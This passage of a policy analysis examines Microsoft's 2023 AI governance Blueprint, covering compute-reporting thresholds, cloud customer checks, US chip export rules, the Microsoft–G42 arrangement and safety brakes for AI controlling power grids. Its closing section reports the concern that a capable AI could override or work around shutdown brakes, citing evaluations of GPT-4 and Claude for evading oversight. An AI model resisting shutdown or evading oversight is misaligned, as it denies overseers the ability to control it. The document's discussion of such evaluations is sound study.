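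A provider can apply such a threshold without reading its customers' data. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so the provider can multiply the hours billed by the chip's speed to estimate the number of operations. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the provider could finish its checks before the customer reached the threshold. If the checks were not complete by then, the provider would cut off access.

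Above the threshold, the provider would collect the customer company's name, registration, directors and tax number. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and collect their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. It would verify this information against government registries, ask what the computing was for and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would keep records of the access it granted or refused.

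Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would report to the government only those large customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on a US sanctions or export control list, or those with strong ties to a country of concern or unexplained funding. A request for far more computing than the leading models needed could also count. A well-known American developer training a model of ordinary frontier size might therefore never appear in a report, whereas Microsoft's suggestion would cover any large run. Egan and Heim's version protects customers' privacy better, but it gives a regulator fewer provider reports to compare with developers' own notices.

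Egan and Heim took their main warning about enforcement from banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted real fines, possibly rewards for whistleblowers, and a power to order a provider to stop serving a customer. They also suggested that officials carry out "spot checks on companies" seeking large amounts of computing. This goes further than the Blueprint, although the checks would target customers suspected of hiding their identity and might not take officials into a data center.

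Egan and Heim acknowledged several gaps in the scheme. It covers the development of models but not their later use. It would also miss smaller specialized models, some of which already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to check it, and Egan and Heim thought the scheme might eventually have to cover such in-house computing, probably under new legal authority. The largest gap is that customers can split their purchases to avoid the checks. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers broke up their payments to stay below the limit, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime.

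### A training run split among three providers

This example shows how structuring could work with computing. Suppose a rule applies at 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A developer rents 30,000 chips, which together perform 1.2×10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. By then the developer has used about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

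If the developer splits the run equally among three providers, each bills $46 million and supplies 3.3×10^25 operations, which is a third of the threshold and below Egan and Heim's 50 percent warning level.

The developer could rent 10,000 chips from each provider at the same time, but the three sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model over long distances. This is one reason developers prefer a single large cluster, a group of chips joined by a fast network. The developer could instead rent 30,000 chips from each provider in turn for 32 days, copying the partly trained model from one provider to the next. The run would still take about 96 days and would need no fast link between the sites.

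Each provider would notice such a customer. Egan and Heim pointed out that chips were scarce enough for large customers to have to request them in advance, and that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. But no provider would know that the customer was also using the other two. Providers could share information, though US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim suggested official guidance on the law and cryptographic methods that let companies find customers they have in common without revealing their full lists. It would be simpler for each provider to report customers well below the threshold to a regulator, which could add up each customer's use across providers.

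Even a single provider's records leave a good deal open:

| What the provider can see | What it cannot tell from this |
|---|---|
| The type of chip and the hours billed | How many useful operations the chips performed |
| The number of chips and how they are networked | Whether they are certainly training a model or serving users |
| The total used by one account | Whether it went into one model or several |
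| The customer's name, payments and internet addresses | Who ultimately controls the customer |
| Use of its own data centers | What the customer rents elsewhere |

The first row matters because chips never run at full speed throughout a training run. If each chip in the illustration has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, a customer billed for 69 million chip-hours could have run any number of operations up to 2.5×10^26. A provider that assumes the maximum speed will report some customers who are below the threshold, but if it guesses the actual speed, it may miss some who are above it.

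A customer's total use can also overstate the computation that went into training a model, because developers run experiments before and during a project. Egan and Heim noted that total use could be two to four times what the training run itself takes. A developer that trains a model with 3.3×10^25 operations could therefore use 10^26 in all, and its bill would look like the bill for a model that took three times as much computation to train. Running a popular model for users can also take tens of thousands of chips for months. The size of the cluster and the way its chips are networked give some indication of what the customer is using them for, and Egan and Heim hoped that patterns in network traffic would eventually give more. The provider usually cannot check directly, because its contracts promise privacy and some services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible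 for the provider to read a customer's data.

Billing data can show which customers to question, but a regulator would need records from the developer or access to the machines to confirm their answers.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, five months after Microsoft published the Blueprint. Under the Defense Production Act, it required anyone developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government, but not to get a license. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. By the end of January 2024, the White House said it was using these powers to compel reports.

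Companies that owned or acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total capacity. The rule covered clusters in a single data center with network connections above 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. This gave the government a list of the largest AI sites. Microsoft had not explicitly proposed such a list, but its data center license would have produced one.

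Reaching the cluster threshold would take 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations a second per chip. The cluster in the illustration had only 30,000, so a company could complete a reportable training run in about three months at a site that it did not have to report.

Biden's order called only for information, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act also lets the president inspect a person's "premises or property" when necessary to administer or enforce the act. The order did not direct officials to visit data centers, and it is uncertain whether a court would have let them do so to check an AI developer's reports. The Blueprint does not mention national inspections, but their legal basis was more plausible than that omission might suggest.

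The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set technical conditions, a model would count if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A foreign developer that rented a self-contained cluster of 30,000 chips for 96 days would have passed the operations threshold but not the cluster threshold, so it could have avoided a report without splitting the run.

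The order required American developers to report their own training but did not require their cloud providers to report it, so it left out the cross-check that made Microsoft's design useful. A provider would have had no duty under the order to reveal a large training run that an American customer had kept secret.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

Commerce published its proposed rule on January 29, 2024. The rule combined the order's reporting requirement for AI training with a broader requirement from an order President Trump issued in January 2021. That earlier order told Commerce to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, because hackers were renting American servers. Egan and Heim had suggested building on it, with light identity checks for cloud customers generally and thorough ones at the frontier of AI.

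The identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to a foreign customer renting one small server for a website as well as one renting thousands of AI chips. Providers would have needed a written program for collecting each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account, and for identifying a corporate customer's beneficial owners. They would have had to verify identities, keep the records for two years after an account closed, and certify their program to Commerce every year. Their foreign resellers would have had to run similar programs. Providers would also have had to ask American customers questions to find out which customers were foreign.

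Commerce proposed identity checks on all foreign customers, whatever they were doing, while Microsoft wanted checks on both domestic and foreign customers, but only in sensitive cases. Under the proposed rule, Commerce could exempt a provider from the checks if it ran an adequate program for detecting and deterring abuse. This exemption would have suited the large cloud companies, which had the detection systems Smith described to the Senate.

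The reports on AI training would have been narrower. A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a covered model. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including the estimated number of operations and expected start and end dates. Commerce did not put a number in its definition of a covered model. It planned to set the technical conditions separately, which would have let it change them more quickly.

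The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, set the penalties. In 2024, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction. For the $139 million run in the illustration, a provider could have been fined up to $278 million. Willful violations carried criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years.

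The strongest argument against such a rule is that it applies to American providers and their resellers, while foreign competitors can sell the same service without asking for identification. Egan and Heim thought that if the United States adopted any such scheme alone, customers who valued privacy might switch to providers in countries with lighter rules. A frontier developer is less likely to leave, because it has few places to find 30,000 chips, than a small business that can rent a server almost anywhere. Commerce's identity checks would have mostly affected customers like the small business.

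President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending its reporting requirements for developers and large clusters and its instruction to collect reports on foreign customers' training runs. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the developer and cluster reports quarterly, but had not finished it by then. Trump's own 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce could still have required the identity checks, but it appears never to have finalized the January 2024 rule.

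### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that included customer checks for AI computing. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill covered American customers. The checks would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which initially meant one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

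The operator of a computing cluster would have had to identify such a customer, record its means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing again, keep records for seven years, and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly, a requirement similar to the second safety brake that Microsoft wanted in licensed data centers.

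SB 1047 defined a cluster by the same capacity as Biden's order, 10^20 operations a second. The checks would have covered a customer that rented 30,000 chips inside a much larger cluster, but not one that used a separate cluster of 30,000. The bill also did not require operators to report large runs to the state, so the attorney general would have had to know enough to ask about them.

Microsoft had proposed much of this in 2023, but it did not necessarily support SB 1047, which also covered developers' safety plans and liability for harm. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, opposed the bill in August 2024 and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, but Microsoft did not necessarily share that position.

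Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous. He did not single out the customer checks, but California left them out of SB 53, which he signed a year later.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Since 2024, Congress has approached customer checks mainly through export controls. US law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a data center outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

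The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled technology and punish violations. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had introduced a Senate version the month before (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A version from September 2024 had stalled in the Senate.

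Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill leaves BIS to decide which technology, countries and uses to control. The bill would not itself order providers to check their customers, but its definition of remote access would give them a strong reason to do so. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, the term covers access by a foreign person on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so a provider that never asked who was renting its chips might find it hard to plead ignorance. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that JPMorgan analysts expected that US authorities might have to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers and obtain licenses.

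The number of providers BIS could reach depends partly on which version of the bill Congress adopts. In a brief titled *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access before the Senate voted. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Commerce expects chip exporters to keep records of the customer checks that foreign data centers carry out. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS had the authority to issue all of the rule. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had urged Congress to pass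 the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Passing the act would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority.

By early December 2026, the Senate had not passed the act as a separate bill, but Congress was close to adopting something similar. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill. That measure includes language, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. It probably carries over at least part of his own bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

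Even if this language becomes law, it will not give a US regulator the reports that Microsoft suggested in 2023. It concerns Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, so an American developer could still train a model of any size in an American data center, and its cloud provider would not have to report the run.

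## US export rules for AI data centers abroad

No US law requires a license to run an AI data center in the United States, but the government controls exports of American AI chips. The Commerce Department has used that power to set conditions on data centers abroad without new legislation. In October 2024 it created a program for approving individual foreign data centers in advance, which came closer to the license Microsoft proposed than any bill in Congress has. The program never applied inside the United States, and Commerce formally abolished it in November 2026.

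### How a chip export license works

BIS began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. Before BIS added more countries in November 2026, exporters needed a license to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

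The exporter applies before shipping and tells BIS what it wants to send, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as security requirements for the building that will house the chips. The license requirement can still apply after the chips leave the United States. A distributor may need another license to send them to another country, or even to transfer them to another company in the same city.

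An export license normally covers a shipment, whereas the license Microsoft proposed would cover the running of a site. BIS can punish an operator that breaks the conditions of an export license and deny it more chips, but the chips it already has will keep working. Individual licenses are also slow for a company that keeps expanding, since each new batch of chips may need another application.

### The validated end user program

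A validated end user is a buyer abroad whom the US government has approved in advance to receive controlled goods under set conditions. BIS already ran such a program for China and India, mainly for chip factories and their suppliers. On October 2, 2024, it added a version for data centers, published in the Federal Register (2024). An approved operator could receive chips under one general authorization instead of applying for individual licenses, as Paul, Weiss' *US Government Eases Export Control Restrictions for AI Chips* (2024) explains. The program was open to data centers in any country where the chips required a license, except countries under an arms embargo. Each approval covered particular sites, and the operator could move chips to another building in the same country only if BIS had approved that building too.

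A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on applications, with Commerce in the chair, according to BIS. Applicants had to give it a list of their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this, and describe any dealings with governments, armed forces or organizations on US restriction lists. They also had to explain:

- how they guarded each building and controlled which employees could enter it or log in to its machines
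- how they monitored activity on the network and would investigate and report incidents
- how much computing each intended use would need
- how they would keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data center

The operator's own government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would remain safe and secure. BIS expected the new program to bring only about ten license applications, which suggests that it had a few large operators in mind.

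If the committee approved, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the permitted chips and the conditions, which it would adapt to the risks of the case. BIS's examples included barring people who worked for organizations or countries of concern, and capping the computing power provided to those organizations or countries. Twice a year, the operator would report its stock of chips, how it was using its computing power, and what each current customer was using. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status at any time.

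Applicants also had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. The text is a little unclear about what they could examine. One paragraph describes reviews of records, such as the half-yearly reports, while others describe checks that the operator is meeting all its conditions. The broader reading is more likely, because BIS listed "inspection/onsite reviews" among its sample conditions and wanted to prevent misuse of the computing power as well as theft of the chips. Officials also can't confirm from paperwork alone that the chips on an inventory are still in the building. BIS did not specify how often officials would visit or how much notice they would give.

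The program contained most of what Microsoft had proposed for data centers and added the inspections that the Blueprint left out:

| | Microsoft's proposed license (2023) | Data center program (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Data centers for highly capable models, in the country issuing the license | Approved data centers abroad |
| Security | Cybersecurity and physical security | Both, plus controls on staff and suppliers |
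| Customers | Identity checks in certain cases | A list of all current and potential customers |
| Use of computing | Possible reports of apparent large training runs | Half-yearly reports on each customer's use |
| Inspection | Not mentioned | On-site reviews by US officials |
| Safety brakes | Required for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Not mentioned |

Some operators would find the customer list hard to accept. For example, a bank that rented a few servers from an approved data center in Abu Dhabi would appear in reports to the US government twice a year.

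The reports would also have come too late to warn BIS of a training run. The operator's report for January to June was due on July 15. If a customer began a 96-day run on January 2, as in the example of the 30,000 rented chips, the run would finish in early April, and BIS might not learn of it for another three months. BIS designed the program mainly to stop China and other adversaries from getting chips or computing power. The program did not require anyone to test a model, or approved operators to check whether a developer had permission to train one.

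The program rewarded companies for accepting inspection, but joining was voluntary. Operators that did not join could still apply for individual licenses, and a rejected application to the program did not count against them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published them.

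The rule divided countries into three groups. It exempted 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, from the chip restrictions, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among the countries that could get no chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). About 120 countries in between, often called Tier 2, could buy chips up to a cap. Orders of up to 1,700 GPUs did not need a license.

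The rule also split the data center program into "national" and "universal" status. National status would give a company approval to build in a particular country, within limits on the number of chips. According to the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* (2025), universal status suited hyperscalers because it gave a company a single authorization for its data centers. Both came with conditions on security and access. Companies with universal status would also face limits on where they could place their AI computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

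If the rule had taken full effect, universal status would have been the closest thing to a data center license for a company like Microsoft. A hyperscaler could hardly have built at scale across the middle group of countries without it, and would have had to meet government security standards to keep it. But the rule would also have given the US government influence over how much each country could build, which Microsoft had never proposed.

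### Microsoft's objection to the caps

In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, Smith opposed the rule's second tier and its "quantitative caps". He objected that the tier included friends of the United States such as Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He wrote that customers in these countries worried they would not be able to buy enough computing in the future, and that they would turn to China. He called the rule a potential "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and recalled how quickly China had gained ground in 5G telecommunications.

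Smith wanted to keep the rule's security conditions, which he called its qualitative provisions. Under them, advanced chips would go only to "certified, secure, and trusted datacenters". He also supported strict requirements on operators to keep chips from reaching China and to prevent adversaries from using advanced AI services. He asked for the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve companies faster and enforce the rule better.

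This position is consistent with the Blueprint. It also served Microsoft's commercial interests, because a company of its size can readily meet strict security requirements, while the caps would limit its sales. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

Smith gave no example of a customer that had switched to a Chinese supplier, so his prediction about China was a guess, though a reasonable one over several years. He also left out the best reason for a cap, which is that a data center is subject to the laws of the country it stands in, and a future government there could demand access to it or take it over. Guards and customer checks can keep chips from being stolen or misused, but they would not prevent this. A cap would limit how much computing power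 the United States could lose in that way.

Smith's support for strict requirements probably included the on-site reviews that BIS had introduced three months before the rule, but he did not mention them. It is fair to conclude that Microsoft accepted government conditions on its foreign data centers and did not object specifically to inspection, although it did not explicitly offer to admit inspectors either.

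### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The older license requirements remained, including those for most of the Middle East. BIS also warned that renting out advanced chips to train models for Chinese companies could support prohibited military or weapons uses, wherever the data center was.

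The replacement took 18 months. The rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It also removed the approval program for data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The program's standard package of security plans, half-yearly reports and on-site reviews ended with it, although BIS can still write conditions into individual licenses.

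BIS now looks mainly at who rents the computing power. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model.

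BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which share resources as if they were one facility, to keep operators from avoiding the threshold by dividing work among several sites. But a Chinese company could perhaps still get around the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because BIS has not created a central register of customers.

The rule can also affect chips already in use. If an operator begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold, it must get authorization for chips it received lawfully, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This is closer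 to a license to operate than earlier chip controls were, because operators with such customers need permission for what they do with their machines, though other operators do not.

BIS also began to require licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Katten describes these reports as monthly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

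Microsoft has got much of what it asked for. The caps are gone, and Microsoft can supply its own data centers in Singapore and Indonesia, two of the countries Smith had named, without the license that a local competitor needs. But the administration also dropped the security standards for trusted data centers that Smith had wanted to keep. Companies could comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change it.

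The new rule could affect Microsoft's business with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. When Margaret Brennan interviewed Smith for CBS News on November 22, 2026, she said that ByteDance was reportedly spending heavily on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, which a Republican committee chair considered unacceptable. Smith answered that TikTok uses AI to help people find what they are looking for. BIS exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier files a report. Microsoft might therefore not need a license if ByteDance used its data centers abroad only for recommendations, but ByteDance could easily exceed the threshold if it also trained general AI models there.

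### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's largest test of chip licensing has been in the UAE. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi firm that Microsoft describes as the country's sovereign AI company. Smith joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025).

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding agreement between two private companies, which they wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says it also consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and changed the text in response. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* likewise describes both governments as consulted, not as parties to the agreement.

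According to Microsoft, the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and "know your customer" practices. These requirements cover most of the duties in the Blueprint's data center license, and a contract put them into effect within a year of the Blueprint's publication. Microsoft's summary does not describe how thoroughly G42 must check customers or which ones it must refuse.

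Microsoft still needed export licenses under the agreement. It obtained its first licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration and used them to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in its own data centers there. Microsoft uses the A100, an older GPU, as a unit of measurement because the shipments included faster models. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed newer Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft attributes the licenses largely to its work on meeting strict security conditions, which it has not described in detail. It expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029.

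Together, the licenses allow the equivalent of 81,900 A100s. If an A100 can perform at most about 3×10^14 operations a second, all of them together can perform roughly 2.5×10^19, a quarter of the capacity at which Biden's 2023 order made a cluster in a single data center reportable. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about four months. These figures only roughly indicate scale, because Microsoft's chips are spread over several data centers and a developer would need most of them in one cluster for such a run. Microsoft says it uses the chips to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. But the same chips can usually also train models, so it matters who checks how they are used.

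Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the companies had "built a strong compliance infrastructure" based on industry practice and auditing standards. It did not name an outside auditor or mention any right of either government's officials to enter the buildings. The Commerce Department can make such access a condition of an export license, as it did for validated end users, but Microsoft has not disclosed whether its licenses include that condition.

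The US government still has strong leverage, because Commerce could refuse to license more chips if G42 or Microsoft broke the agreement. The other company could presumably enforce the contract as well. But Commerce can only respond to a breach it finds out about. Microsoft has a reason to supervise G42 carefully, because its own licenses depend on Washington's trust, but it also owns part of G42 and wants it to succeed.

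Smith's public comments on G42 reflect both interests. In late 2025 he said the company had made "enormous progress" in building the systems it needed to comply with US law, and that he thought direct access to the most advanced chips would be part of its future, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. As a member of G42's board, he was well placed to know about its progress but was not an independent judge of it.

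The November 2026 rule may have made such trust more valuable. Holland & Knight reports that chips for the UAE still require a license, except in transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention this exception. If Holland & Knight's account is right, advance approval is still available to a few companies in one country, even though BIS has abolished the general program.

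### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, the day after the new export rule took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centers in other countries. He wanted them to build at home and compared building abroad to chip manufacturing's move overseas, which he called "very destructive to our country", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He had not yet told his staff about the idea.

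It was unclear whether Trump meant a tax or a ban. WFTV quotes him as saying companies could build abroad if they paid, but according to the White House summary cited in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), he said he would not allow it at all. Only Congress can impose a tax, and Trump named no rate, date or legal authority, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not discussed the proposal with the president.

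Even a modest penalty could cost Microsoft a great deal. It has more than 600 data centers in 34 countries, according to CBS News. NDTV reports that it plans to invest $17.5 billion in India alone between 2026 and 2029, partly to expand its data centers in Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune.

Smith replied cautiously in the same CBS interview in which he discussed ByteDance. He said Trump was making "an important point" and suggested that the administration might want companies to train the most advanced models in the United States, adding that there was "room to have that kind of conversation". But he said most data centers have to be near their customers and provide ordinary cloud services, such as video, games and business software, which increasingly include some AI. He said "you can't support Helsinki from New Jersey", just as a power plant in New Jersey could not supply Helsinki with electricity.

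Smith came close to offering Trump a compromise on banning training abroad, though he did not agree to a ban. Such a ban would probably affect little of Microsoft's business. Smith had written in February 2025 that a solid majority of the company's computing power would remain in the United States, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in Iowa. A tax on every foreign data center would affect far more of Microsoft's business, including its sites in the UAE.

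Smith was right that distance matters for many services. A user in Helsinki notices delays when the data center is far away, while a model can be trained far from the people who will use it. But the government could not enforce his distinction between serving users and training models by looking at where companies build, because a large cluster that serves customers this month may be able to train a model next month. Officials would need to know how operators use their chips abroad. The validated end user program would have given them reports on this every six months and a right to inspect sites, but BIS had formally abolished it the day before Trump spoke.

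## Safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure

Export rules may keep chips from the wrong customers, but they don't address the risk that a permitted customer's AI system will malfunction while running a power grid. For that risk, the Blueprint proposes safety brakes, which are built-in ways to shut the system down. Microsoft wanted governments to require them by law and gave the proposal its own chapter, before the one on licensing.

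### Microsoft's four steps

In the first step, the government would define which AI systems need a brake. The US Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure, which covers 16 sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Microsoft did not want the rule to apply to all AI in those sectors. A power company could use a customer service chatbot without a brake, for example. As a starting point for discussion, Microsoft suggested covering systems that:

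- take decisions or actions affecting large networked systems
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs
- operate autonomously or semi-autonomously
- pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm

The four criteria are joined by "and", so a system would apparently have to meet all of them. An AI that sets every traffic light in a city would probably qualify. One that only forecasts electricity demand for a human dispatcher probably would not, although a dispatcher who always trusts the forecast could cause the same blackout as an AI that controlled the grid directly.

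The second step is to build brakes into the system at more than one level. Microsoft thought a covered system should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and must be able to disengage or deactivate if it misbehaves. The paper's foreword gives this duty to the companies that operate the systems, but the later chapter gives it to the developers. A law would probably have to bind both, because a water company that buys a finished control system may be unable to add a brake to it, and the developer of a general model may not know that someone is using it to run a waterworks.

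In the third step, the government would make sure that operators test and monitor their systems. Microsoft wanted operators to review an advanced model in the context of its use, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. They would test each component as well as the whole system. Microsoft also thought it should be "provable" that people remain in control at all times. Nobody can prove much about how a large neural network will behave, but engineers can thoroughly test a switch that disconnects the AI, so this standard makes more sense for the brake.

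The fourth step would allow these systems to run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would control the second brake. If a power company ran the AI in its own licensed data center, it would control both brakes, and a single mistake by its staff could disable both.

### Where the elevator analogy fails

Microsoft's main example was the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854. Otis had the cable cut while he stood above a crowd, and the brake caught the car. Microsoft credits the demonstration with persuading people to trust elevators, which made tall buildings practical.

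An elevator is safe when it stops, since the passengers may have to wait but will not fall. A power grid has no equivalent safe state, because the output of power stations must keep matching what customers use. If an AI does the matching, shutting off the AI is safe only if another controller can take over.

Suppose an AI controls the power stations on an island that uses 10,000 megawatts (the figures are illustrative). In the early evening, demand rises by 50 megawatts a minute, and the AI orders the stations to produce more. Then it starts sending wrong orders, and an engineer at the grid company cuts it off. The stations continue at their current output while demand keeps rising. If automatic equipment at the stations can add 300 megawatts without instructions, it can meet the extra demand for six minutes. After that, the island is short of power, and protective switches start disconnecting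 neighborhoods to save the rest of the grid.

Within those six minutes, the engineer has to hand control to a conventional program or to trained staff. Either one needs live measurements and a working connection to the power stations. Staff also need practice, since people who have not run the grid by hand for years may not manage it in an emergency.

If the first brake fails and the AI's orders keep reaching the stations, the grid company calls the data center, whose operator shuts down the servers running the model. This stops the wrong orders, but the data center operator cannot run the island's power stations. A backup controller still has to take over within six minutes, or sooner if the wrong orders have already used up some of the reserve. The backup should therefore start automatically when the AI's orders stop arriving, and it should run outside the data center so that shutting down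 the servers does not disable it too.

The second brake is also hard to use because the data center operator can't tell from its servers whether the orders they produce are right or wrong. It would have to wait for a call from the grid company or for an alarm that the two had agreed on in advance. If it acted alone and misjudged the situation, it could cause the blackout it wanted to prevent. Each brake also gives attackers another way to switch off the controller, so the operator would have to protect the brake as carefully as the AI.

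Safety brakes can still be a good idea despite these difficulties. Microsoft placed them within a wider approach to system safety, mentioned resilience, and accepted that a brake might slow a system down rather than stop it. Competent engineers working from those principles would probably install a backup. But the Blueprint never mentions one, and a law that copied only its requirement to "disengage or deactivate" could leave a utility with a working brake and no safe way to use it. Microsoft's aviation example is a better guide than the elevator, because aircraft systems warn of collisions but pilots make the critical decisions and can fly the plane themselves.

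### Could a capable system get around the brake?

Microsoft anticipated the objection that an AI more capable than people could override its brakes, or predict how people would respond and work around the brakes. In reply, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, of whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The center had concluded that the models lacked the capabilities to do so. Microsoft called for continued research and an industry-wide commitment to such tests, and said the need to prepare for stronger models was a reason to license them.

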